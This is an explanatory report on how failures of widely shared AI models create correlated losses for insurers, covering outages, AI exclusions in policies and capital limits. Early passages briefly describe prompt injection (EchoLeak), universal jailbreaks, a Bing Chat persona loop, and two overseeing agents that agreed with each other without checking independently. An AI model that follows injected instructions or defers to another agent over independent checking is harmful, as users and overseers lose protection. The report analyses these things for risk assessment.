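**Security flaws.** Researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building AI agents, that could have exposed the customer records of every company using it. Another flaw, called EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. It allowed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads, without the user clicking on anything.

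Some weaknesses extend across providers, including universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards of many models, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. Trout and colleagues report that such broad attacks exist only as demonstrations and that none has caused a major loss. Security researchers found most of the documented flaws. If criminals found one first, the number of victims would depend on how many firms they could reach before the provider fixed it.

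A new model can also raise the risk for many firms even if the model itself has no defect. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Firms that had never used the model still had to worry about attackers with similar tools.

**Court rulings.** Suppose an appeals court held companies responsible for any harmful advice their AI systems gave, even if the companies had been careful. Every company in that court's jurisdiction would face more claims, whichever model it used, and the ruling might apply to advice already given. Insurers could charge more for new policies but not for those they had already sold.

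Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance near collapse in the 1980s. A ruling would normally bind only one state or country, so an insurer could reduce this risk by selling in many. The insurer could not rely on recovering what it paid in claims from the model's provider. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, summarises a reinsurance broker's finding that contracts often limit what the provider owes.

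Agents can also spread mistakes to each other. In early 2023, users prompted Microsoft's Bing Chat to act "evil" and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out again. The loop caused no great harm, but Trout and colleagues worry that a similar one could spread losses among agents that trade or negotiate with each other. They estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

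### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The American government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards, and had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using them. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

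*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies that had built Fable into their systems could suffer interruptions, but Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Companies whose systems automatically adopted the newest model had particular reason to check which model they were running. The firm also advised clients to review their promises to customers, data rules and testing requirements before moving work to another model. A bank using Fable to assess loans might need weeks of tests before switching, though a company using it to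 draft internal emails could probably switch in minutes.

Neither the law firm nor Bove mentions a customer that lost money. This suggests that most companies could do without the two models for a while, though some may have lost money without saying so publicly. Waiting periods in cyber policies last only hours, so they would have done little to protect insurers from claims.

A company that kept Fable as a backup for Mythos, or the reverse, lost both in the suspension, because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A rival's newest model might not have been available either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A government worried about what models can do may restrict several providers' best models at once.

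### What a second provider protects against

Many companies already pay more than one provider. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in Kharazian's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid any AI provider. So at least 28.6% paid both, or half of those that paid for any AI. In a separate panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, cited by a16z, about 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), from a French technology site, reports that business customers readily switch models as quality and prices change.

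These figures show that many companies could switch, but not that they could do so during an outage. A company may pay Anthropic for its programmers and OpenAI for its sales staff without preparing either model to do the other's work. In Marshall's survey, only 17 of the 45 enterprises that had Anthropic's agent platform used it as their main one. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider, but cite no data. Leung and colleagues sensibly write that a second source must be "real rather than nominal".

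Even a well-prepared backup might be overloaded if everyone needed it at once. Based on Menlo Ventures' spending shares, OpenAI and Google would have to serve about 2.4 times their usual business if all of Anthropic's API business moved to them. Spending is only a rough measure of computing demand, and not every customer would move. Still, the surge could slow or overload both providers, and an overload could spread the outage to all three companies. Trout and colleagues suggest standard systems for spreading the extra demand.

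A second provider gives much less protection against wrong answers than against outages. A company switches models when it knows the first one has failed. An outage is obvious, but a model that gives wrong tax advice still seems to work normally, so its users have no reason to switch.

A company could instead send every question to two models and investigate when they disagree. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many. When both give the same wrong answer, the company sees no disagreement to investigate and may become more confident in the mistake.

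Models from different providers might well make the same mistakes, because their developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. Measuring how often this happens requires asking many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Accuracy scores alone are not enough, because two models that are each right 95% of the time may share all of their mistakes or none.

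Agreement between AI systems can also mislead when they are right. In an experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents received the same scam message and each correctly judged it fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing.

Shared mistakes matter to insurers because they can reduce the benefit of spreading policyholders across providers. In the earlier pool of 10,000 policies, one event with a 1% yearly chance cost $2 billion. If the policyholders are split equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, events are three times as frequent but each costs about $667 million. The 1-in-200-year loss falls from about $2.08 billion to about $750 million, so the insurer needs far less capital.

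If one-fifth of this risk comes from mistakes that all three providers' models share, each provider has a 0.8% annual chance of failing alone, and there is a 0.2% annual chance that all three fail together. The 1-in-200-year loss is still about $750 million, because a joint failure happens only once in 500 years on average. But it would cost $2 billion. Spreading policies among providers would help this insurer in most bad years, but its regulatory capital would be far too small for a joint failure.

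### Why most failures may stay small

Firms that share a model often use it for different things. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October 2026. A model that starts giving bad tax advice does little harm to a company that uses it only to write software. Customer service and support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. If that share keeps growing, more of a model's mistakes will reach people outside the company, who may sue.

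Providers also sell several families of models, such as small, fast ones and larger ones that reason for longer, and these tend to fail in different ways. This variety is limited, since four of the most capable model lines (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of spending in October.

A rough calculation shows how these differences reduce the number of losses. Of 10,000 policyholders, suppose that:

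- 45% use the provider whose model fails;
- half of those use the faulty model;
- one-fifth of those use it for the affected task;
- half of those fail to catch the mistake before it causes a loss.

That leaves 225 firms with a loss, compared with 2,000 in the shared event assumed earlier. This is still more than twice the 100 losses the insurer expects in a year. If the fault affected something every user relied on, such as reading documents accurately, the number would rise to 1,125. All the fractions except the first are invented for illustration, and insurers would have to investigate their own customers to find the real ones.

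Quick repairs also limit the damage. Insurers are still paying asbestos claims because people breathed it in for decades before the illnesses and lawsuits appeared. Trout and colleagues argue that AI is less likely to build up such hidden losses, because developers replace much of the technology every few months. This is an advantage, but frequent updates also give providers more chances to introduce a fault. And repairing a model does not correct errors it has already caused, such as those in tax returns an accountancy has filed.

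The record so far is somewhat reassuring. Trout and colleagues compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and found that use had grown substantially faster than incidents since 2023. They caution that they had only three yearly data points and that the comparison does not measure how losses are distributed. The distribution matters because a model could become more reliable for each user while its worst shared failure became larger.

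The lack of a mass loss is weak evidence too. An event with a 10% chance each year has a 73% chance of not happening in three years. Insurers can also learn little about the present from the early years, because far fewer businesses depended on AI then. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies' spending on deployed AI rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $177 billion by September 2026. Three years without a mass loss make it unlikely that large shared failures are frequent, but insurers cannot use them to tell a 1-in-20-year risk from a 1-in-200-year one.

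### Outages in the same week can have separate causes

If five large organisations that use the same AI model have outages in the same week, each outage may still have its own cause, such as a failed network device at one organisation and a power cut at another.

Clusters like this can happen by chance. If notable outages occurred at random about once a week on average, roughly one year in six would have a calendar week with five or more. So how surprising the cluster is depends on how many outages count as notable, and people tend to decide that after seeing the cluster.

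Even if no shared model fails, AI may make outages more frequent across many organisations by putting them under the same pressures. For example, if AI tools find many software flaws at once, organisations may hurry to fix them, and a defective fix can cause an outage, as one did to Microsoft's email service in November 2026.

Timing can also hide a common cause. If one faulty model update led an accounting firm to file bad returns and a lender to approve bad loans, their clients might sue in different years, and the two claims would look unrelated. To connect them, an insurer would need records of which model version produced each answer.

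## 2024–2026: Insurers write AI out of standard policies

An insurer that cannot tell which of its customers share a model can protect itself by excluding AI altogether. American insurers began filing such exclusions in August 2025, and within a year they had filed them in every state except Minnesota. Nobody has published a count of the policies that include them. The standard wording applies to general liability insurance, which would cover few of the losses from a shared model's wrong answers. Professional liability insurance would cover more of them, and some insurers have written their own, much broader exclusions for those policies.

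### Which existing policies might pay

Four kinds of policy matter most after a shared AI model fails:

| Policy | What it normally requires | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Property, with business-interruption cover | Physical loss or damage | Seldom pays |
| Cyber, with cover for suppliers' failures | An attack, or a covered breakdown that outlasts the waiting period | May pay for a long outage |
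| Professional liability | A client's claim that the firm's work was wrong | May pay for wrong answers |
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | Pays only for harm of those kinds |

An AI outage normally causes no physical damage, so a property policy is unlikely to cover it. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), a law firm's note to policyholders, suggests that cyber or property insurance might pay when a failed logistics platform disrupts a supply chain. But the COVID-19 rulings make a property claim doubtful in most states. Merck's policies counted corrupted data as physical loss, but a hosted model that stops responding does not corrupt its customers' data.

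Cyber policies fit an outage better, though with the limits that the cloud failures exposed. They also cover many attacks, and in September 2026 the insurer Beazley added wording to confirm that this includes attacks that use AI. According to Rosanes (2026), in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, the wording does not settle what happens when the policyholder's own AI causes the loss. Such a claim can depend on how the policy defines "user". CSIS describes advice to security chiefs to check this definition, because a policy that limits the term to employees and contractors may not cover an AI agent that misuses its access.

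The accountancy that files bad tax returns would normally claim on its professional liability insurance. General liability insurance would not apply, because the client has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. Other policies could cover particular mistakes. If a hiring tool discriminated against applicants, for example, the employer might claim on its employment practices insurance.

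Most of these policies neither name nor exclude AI, so any cover they give is "silent". CSIS cites a July 2026 report that estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover that nobody had priced. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells explicit AI cover, but the reinsurance broker Lockton Re also wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

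A firm without cover could try to recover its losses from the model's provider, but it would not get much. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. At the median spending of about $16 per employee a month, a firm of 20 people could recover at most about $3,840. OpenAI, Anthropic and some other providers make an exception for intellectual property claims.

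### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafted the standard terrorism and virus exclusions, published its AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Insurers can choose among three main versions. CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury (ISO, *Exclusion*, 2025). CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products and finished work, where it excludes bodily injury and property damage.

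All three exclusions define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", the American association of independent insurance agents. (Verisk owns ISO.) Every general-purpose language model meets that definition, but other AI systems may not. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) justifies the exclusions with the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products. If a system only sorts good parts from bad ones, a court might find that the exclusions do not apply because it creates no content, unless "responses" includes a verdict on a part.

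The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion, form PC 51380, for professional liability, directors' and officers' liability and fiduciary liability policies. It excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, according to the law firm Hunton's article in National Law Review, *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. These include claims over promises made by a chatbot, products that incorporate AI, and a firm's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. The form defines AI to include systems that infer how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would cover the vision system. Hunton doubts that brokers, claims handlers or judges could apply such a definition consistently.

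Specialist insurers of architects and engineers have a third kind of exclusion, which targets specifications, code and drawings that AI produces.

To compare these wordings, suppose an update makes a widely used model miscalculate loads. A contractor uses the model to draw a steel canopy, and an engineering firm approves the drawing. A year later the canopy falls on a visitor, who sues both firms. The same update also causes an accounting firm to file an incorrect tax return, and its client sues to recover the penalty.

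| Exclusion | Visitor's injury claim | Client's tax claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47, on general liability | Removes the contractor's cover | No effect, as the policy never covered it |
| CG 40 48, on general liability | No effect | No effect |
| CG 35 08, on cover for finished work | Removes the contractor's cover | No effect |
| Berkley's form, on professional liability | Removes the engineers' cover | Removes the accountancy's cover |
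| Design exclusions, on engineers' professional liability | Removes the engineers' cover | No effect |

The contractor might argue that people caused the accident by approving a bad drawing. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* uses a similar example and warns that an insurer may deny the claim even if staff reviewed the drawing. It adds that the exclusion may apply when a vendor or consultant used the AI. But Jones Day says courts read exclusions narrowly and require clear language. No court has yet set a precedent on these forms.

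Such exclusions could also change what people put in their lawsuits. A client who sues an accountancy usually wants the accountancy's insurer to pay, and so has a reason to blame careless work and not mention AI. Some owners of closed restaurants likewise had a reason not to say that the virus was on their premises. If many plaintiffs leave AI out, insurers will find it harder to tell how many claims a shared model has caused.

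None of these forms distinguishes an isolated mistake from a fault at a model provider that causes losses at thousands of firms. Like the virus exclusion, they remove losses of every size. Insurers could instead exclude only large failures at a provider, or cap the total payout for such failures. Leung and colleagues expect such terms to appear before any government programme does.

Some insurers instead use sublimits, which cover AI losses only up to a small fraction of the policy's limit. A sublimit reduces the insurer's accumulated exposure while giving a small firm some protection. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it is also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

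### Approved forms and actual policies

On April 23, 2026, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. The report, which PYMNTS summarises in *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, named Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

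Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurers' regulatory filings, found a different approval rate in filings made between January 1 and April 21, 2026. Regulators had approved just over 41% of the AI exclusions and refused less than 1%, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The rest were presumably still pending or had been withdrawn. The Information may have left such filings out, or counted requests over a longer period. Regulators rarely refused exclusions on either count. When they did object, they cited overly broad wording, missing definitions of generative AI, conflicts with new state laws, or language that freed the insurer from defending the policyholder in court.

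The largest count runs to July 31, 2026, and comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the company found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force, and none from before mid-2025. An insurer that files one form in 50 jurisdictions creates 50 records, so the total overstates the number of separate forms. The records average about 82 per jurisdiction across 49 states and the District of Columbia, which is the same order of magnitude as 60 insurers, some of which filed several forms or filed through several subsidiaries. The count omits insurers outside the ordinary licensed market, which generally do not have to file their wording.

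A form is "in force" here if an insurer may use it, even if the insurer has not attached it to any policy. AIG has permission to exclude AI but has said it has no current plans to do so. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer might apply only to its riskiest customers. Some states treat a form as approved if the regulator does not object within a set time, so an approval may involve little scrutiny.

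In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). George Lewin-Smith, a founder of the AI insurer Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but his company sells the cover that the forms remove. Gallagher reports that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) wrote in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability insurance. The January 2027 renewals should show more clearly how far the exclusions have spread.

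About 40% of the AI exclusions insurers filed apply to umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a firm has used up its ordinary liability cover. These exclusions protect insurers against very large individual lawsuits, but they do less against a shared failure that causes many moderate losses. If 2,000 firms each faced a $300,000 claim and had $1 million of ordinary cover, the ordinary insurers would owe the whole $600 million and the excess insurers nothing. Insuraviews expects ordinary insurers to follow with their own exclusions.

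### Reinsurers before the January 2027 renewals

Reinsurers drove the exclusion of terrorism by dropping it from nearly all their contracts in January 2002. They have made no comparable public demand over AI. CSIS says that insurers and reinsurers are deciding how to treat AI partly through reinsurance contracts, but it gives no example, and such contracts are private.

Market conditions make a sudden withdrawal less likely. Green (2026), in *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*, reports that reinsurers expect to renew at prices at least 10% lower. When prices are falling, an insurer that dislikes one reinsurer's AI exclusion can find another reinsurer more easily than it could after September 11. But Green's article is about catastrophe models. Liability reinsurance matters more for AI, and its prices may be moving differently.

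Leung and colleagues see two main options for reinsurers. Reinsurers could treat the failure of a widely used model as a single catastrophe, like a named storm, and set a limit for it. Or they could exclude it from ordinary reinsurance and sell separate cover for the accumulated loss. The second option would push insurers to exclude the same failures from their own policies, just as reinsurers' exclusions pushed them to exclude terrorism.

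### The new AI policies

Some insurers now sell affirmative cover for AI, either as a separate policy or as an addition to an existing one. These products differ in whom they cover and in what triggers payment:

| Product | Launch | What it covers | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | An AI system that performs below an agreed level | Not given |
| AXA XL endorsement to cyber policies | October 2024 | Poisoned training data, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for firms with their own models | Not given |
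| Armilla | April 2025 | Model errors, including false answers | $25 million |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Failures of AI agents, after an audit | $50 million |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Legal claims over generative AI that a firm buys from others | Not given |

The $25–50 million limits cited in many accounts are the most a single customer can buy, and many policies offer far less. PYMNTS reports limits from $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars.

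Munich Re's product shows how an insurer can cover AI while controlling its total exposure. A company that sells an AI system guarantees its customers a certain accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system falls short. Each guarantee has its own limit, the premium rises with the volume of use, and regular reports let Munich Re notice when several systems start to fail together. Munich Re gets earlier warning than it would under a professional liability policy, but the product covers only systems whose performance both sides can measure.

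AXA XL's endorsement covers firms that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT, so it misses most of the firms that depend on a shared model. Testudo instead covers firms that build vendors' AI into their operations, and the first version of its product excludes companies that develop or customise models. Testudo promises to avoid time-consuming audits. Of the products in the table, Testudo's best fits the customers of a shared model, so it could also build up losses from one provider fastest.

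Contractors have fewer options. Trades Coverage found no licensed insurer offering them a separate AI policy to replace the coverage that the ISO forms remove. Firms whose insurers excluded cyber losses could usually buy a separate cyber policy.

Insurers are expanding AI cover in other ways. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted policies for claims that AI-generated content infringes someone's rights. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies named AI as a priority for specialised insurance.

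Demand looks strong, at least in surveys. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Like buyers of cyber insurance, and unlike buyers of pandemic insurance, they see a use for the cover even in ordinary years. But a 10% increase is far less than insurers would need to cover a shared event, which raised the premium in the pool of 10,000 policies from about $8,240 to $29,800.

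### What 1,430 combinations of threat and policy show

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of this market. They listed 26 insurance products or exclusions and 55 ways that AI can cause a loss, such as false answers, biased decisions and stolen data. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents current to May 2026, and settled disagreements by discussion.

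| Classification | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | |

The map records what insurers advertise, which may differ from what they would pay. The researchers did not see the contracts and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. They call the 243 an upper bound and say a count based on policy wording would be substantially lower. None of the AI products they studied has a full public claims record.

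The totals are also a poor measure of how much cover businesses have. Of the 26 items, 14 were affirmative AI products, six were existing kinds of insurance and six were exclusions, so the mix of items partly determined the result. Each combination counts equally, whether it involves a product with a handful of customers or a form that could appear on millions of policies. The researchers also read the ISO exclusions narrowly and counted only three threats as excluded, compared with 39 for Berkley's form. If courts read "arising out of" broadly, the ISO figure would be much higher.

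An October 2025 table from the Geneva Association, adapted from work by the broker Aon, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight ordinary lines of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these gaps probably reflect the ordinary division between policies. Few buyers would expect employment insurance to pay for patent infringement, with or without AI. The table also came out before the ISO forms took effect, although CSIS presents it as a picture of insurers' retreat.

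Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the accumulated losses of many insured firms when a provider's shared model fails. AIUC's policy, one from the Lloyd's insurer Apollo, and standard cyber policies might each pay a single firm's claim after such a failure, but none explicitly covers it, so their map marks these policies as silent. The gap is therefore mainly in protection for insurers. A firm with an Armilla policy might be paid for losses from a false answer even if thousands of other firms received the same one, provided Armilla's backers could afford all the claims.

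A companion study by the same group suggests that insurers do not focus their cover on the threats reported most often. It matched the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as the world changes, which had caused no recorded incident. Only three covered fraud with faked voices or video, the most frequent recent problem. The public record probably understates drift, because companies can hide it more easily than fraud.

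### Comparison with the terrorism and virus exclusions

| | Terrorism, 2001–02 | Viruses, 2006 | AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 45 states within about three months | ISO proposed a start within six months | 49 states within about a year |
| Main route | Reinsurers and ISO | ISO and another drafting body | ISO and individual insurers |
| Regulators' response | Negotiated a $25 million threshold and an end date | Approved, with no threshold or end date | Refused under 1% of filings by April 2026 |
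| Major loss first? | Yes, about $40 billion | No | No, though lawsuits were rising |

AI exclusions have spread more slowly than terrorism exclusions did, partly because insurers face no deadline like January 2002, when their reinsurance expired. They have spread mainly by copying, as the virus exclusions did. Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI filings that Insuraviews studied, and the wording closely followed ISO's. If AI exclusions follow the pattern of the virus exclusions, new capital alone will not bring the cover back.

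Regulators seem to have worried less about AI exclusions than about terrorism exclusions. In January 2002 Florida was one of five states that had not accepted ISO's terrorism wording. In 2026 it was among the three states that approved the most AI exclusions, along with Connecticut and Maryland. Insuraviews' presenters said regulators were treating these exclusions as a normal way of managing risk, which is easier to do when no business has yet needed the excluded cover.

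In 2006, ISO claimed that existing policies had not paid for losses from viruses. The industry has made no such general claim about AI, and that may matter in court. Lam says nobody contemplated AI risks when insurers wrote the old policies, and CSIS says people generally agree that those policies cover AI. A firm whose policy has no AI exclusion can therefore point to a competitor's policy that has one as a sign that insurers thought the exclusion necessary. Policyholders tried the same argument after COVID-19 with little success, but they also had to prove physical loss.

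The lawsuits that worry insurers mostly arise from what particular companies did, not from failures of shared AI models. American suits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to data compiled by Testudo. Most AI suits so far concern intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to shareholders, and a few such suits can cost an insurer a great deal. Insurers are excluding correlated failures along with these risks, though no correlated failure has yet produced a large claim.

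The virus exclusion caused little trouble before 2020 because few businesses depended on having the cover. AI exclusions might be noticed sooner because many construction contracts require the contractor to carry standard general liability insurance. Gallagher warns that a firm with the CG 40 47 exclusion on its policy could breach such a contract or lose a bid. Mortgage lenders' insurance requirements had a similar effect after 2001, helping to turn missing terrorism cover into a political issue. However, most construction contracts do not mention AI, so the parties may discover the problem only after an accident.

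### Unpriced cover and confusing exclusions

Insurers have a reasonable case for excluding a risk they never priced. If they leave AI risk in old policies, they collect no premium for it and cannot estimate their total exposure across policies. A mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market found that underwriters collected little data on how customers use AI. Lam argues that without exclusions, underwriters might decline to insure a risk altogether. A contractor would then be worse off than with a policy that excludes only AI.

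Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said in October 2026 that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He noted there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer said that when AI is only a new way for an old risk to arise, nobody can separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh is a broker, so it gains when its clients can buy broad cover, but the canopy example supports Studer's point. The contractor, the engineers and the model all contributed to the accident, and the insurer's duty to pay would depend on how much weight a court gave the model's role.

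AI exclusions will remove more coverage as AI becomes part of ordinary work. Insurers could move cyber losses into separate policies because a hacking attack is usually a distinct event. AI losses would be harder to separate if nearly every drawing, letter and tax return involved AI. An exclusion as broad as Berkley's would then remove most of a professional liability policy's useful coverage, and customers would have good reason to buy elsewhere. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that this pressure may make some insurers hesitate to adopt exclusions and lead others to charge extra for AI instead.

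Insurers could end unpriced cover without excluding every AI loss. An insurer that mainly feared accumulation could exclude a failure of a provider's model only if it caused losses above a set total across the market, and keep covering isolated mistakes, which pool well. The $25 million threshold for terrorism worked this way. Its drawback was that a policyholder could not know whether it was covered until other firms' losses had been added up. With AI, that could take years, and the parties would first have to agree on which wrong answers came from the same fault.

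Insuraviews' presenters expect a different compromise, in which insurers impose blanket exclusions on some customers and cover others that disclose their use of AI and let the insurer check it. This condition would exclude firms that do not know which models their software uses. From the rest, insurers would learn how many of their customers depend on the same model, which is the information they most lack about accumulation.

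## 2025–2026: How much private capital could carry

An insurer that knew which customers relied on one model would still have to decide whether to cover that model's failure. The insurance industry has enough capital to pay for a fairly large failure once. It is harder to persuade investors to keep that capital ready for an event that may not come for decades, at a price policyholders will accept. The most readily available tool, the sublimit, leaves more of the loss with the firms that use the model.

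### Which criteria a shared failure meets

Leung and colleagues condense Berliner's criteria into six and apply them to particular kinds of AI loss. They reach different verdicts on false answers and on the failure of a shared model:

| Criterion | A model's false answers | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses strike at random | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate likelihood and size | Met | Partly met |
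| Losses are independent | Met | Fails |
| The largest loss has a bound | Met | Fails |
| Buyer and insurer can agree on a premium | Met | Fails |
| Cover does not encourage deliberate or careless losses | Met | Met |

The conclusion about false answers assumes that mistakes at different firms are mostly unrelated. If an update made a model give the same false answer to everyone, the loss would belong in the right-hand column.

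Losses from a shared model are clearly not independent, but Leung and colleagues' claim that the largest loss is unbounded is less convincing. They base it on the large and growing number of firms using a model. But every policy has a limit, so on any given day an insurer's largest possible loss is roughly the sum of the limits it has sold. If 50,000 firms each had a $5 million limit, the bound would be $250 billion, about an eighth of the $2 trillion in capital that Schanz and colleagues attributed to the world's non-life insurers in 2021.

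The bound on insurers' losses is hard to calculate in practice. Some liability policies pay for legal defence on top of the limit, and the British lockdown cases showed that an insurer can owe the policy limit once or forty times, depending on what counts as an occurrence. Insurers could fix this by capping the total each policy pays in a year, including legal costs. That would set a firm bound, though it might be too high to be useful.

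Leung and colleagues write that a premium high enough for the worst case would exceed what any customer would plausibly pay. This conclusion follows largely from the failures not being independent. They do not calculate the premium, which would depend heavily on what else the insurer's capital supports.

Two other verdicts from Leung and colleagues look generous. They see little moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, because customers do not control the provider. Yet customers decide whether to check a model's answers and keep a second provider ready, and full cover would give them less reason to pay for either. To estimate the risk, Leung and colleagues suggest using the status pages and incident reports that providers publish. These help with outages, but a model can give wrong answers while its status page shows no problems. CyberCube, which sells risk models to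 insurers, likewise notes that AI can cause harm even when it works as designed.

Leung and colleagues point out that an exclusion is an insurer's choice and that another insurer may sell the excluded cover. The many exclusions in the Geneva Association's October 2025 table therefore do not show whether the risk is insurable.

### A $20 billion failure

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose 50,000 insured firms use one provider's model, a faulty update leads 20% of them to claim, and the average covered loss is $2 million. Insurers would then owe $20 billion on 10,000 claims. If every policy had a $250,000 sublimit for AI losses, insurers would owe at most $2.5 billion, and the firms would bear at least $17.5 billion. A firm with a $2 million loss would recover an eighth of it.

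The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Scenario | Claims | Insurers owe | With the sublimit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,000 | $20 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Only 5% of firms claim | 2,500 | $5 billion | $625 million |
| Average loss of $200,000 | 10,000 | $2 billion | up to $2 billion |
| 200,000 insured firms, of which 25% claim | 50,000 | $100 billion | $12.5 billion |

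The 5% and 25% come from the earlier rough calculation of the share of a provider's customers that would suffer a loss. It was 5% for a fault in one task and 25% for a fault in something every user relied on.

An average can also hide very unequal losses. NotPetya, where two claims made up most of the insured loss, suggests that this can happen. If 9,000 of the 10,000 firms lose $100,000 each and the other 1,000 lose $19.1 million each, the total is still $20 billion, but insurers would owe only $1.15 billion with the sublimit. The 9,000 firms with smaller losses would recover everything, while the other 1,000 would recover about 1%. A sublimit therefore treats small firms quite well if their losses are small.

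A $20 billion bill would exceed a year's global cyber premium, which Trout and colleagues put at about $16 billion. It would be less than the roughly $35 billion 1-in-200-year cyber loss implied by a widely used model, and about half of what insurers paid after September 11. It would use 1% of the $2 trillion in non-life capital, and the $100 billion case would use 5%. With the sublimit, the original scenario would cost insurers about 16% of a year's cyber premium.

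These comparisons make the loss look easier to bear than it would be. The $2 trillion also backs car, home and hurricane insurance, and only the insurers that sold the policies would owe anything. If ten insurers had sold equal shares of the 50,000 policies, each would owe $2 billion. Lawsuits over wrong answers might take five years to settle, which would reduce the cash needed to about $4 billion a year across all ten. The delay would help less with solvency, because insurers must set money aside for claims they expect from past events, including claims nobody has reported yet.

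Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and they call anything above about $50 billion all but uninsurable. The $50 billion figure is a rule of thumb and refers to the total loss, including the uninsured part. If insurance covered a fifth of a $50 billion failure, insurers would owe $10 billion.

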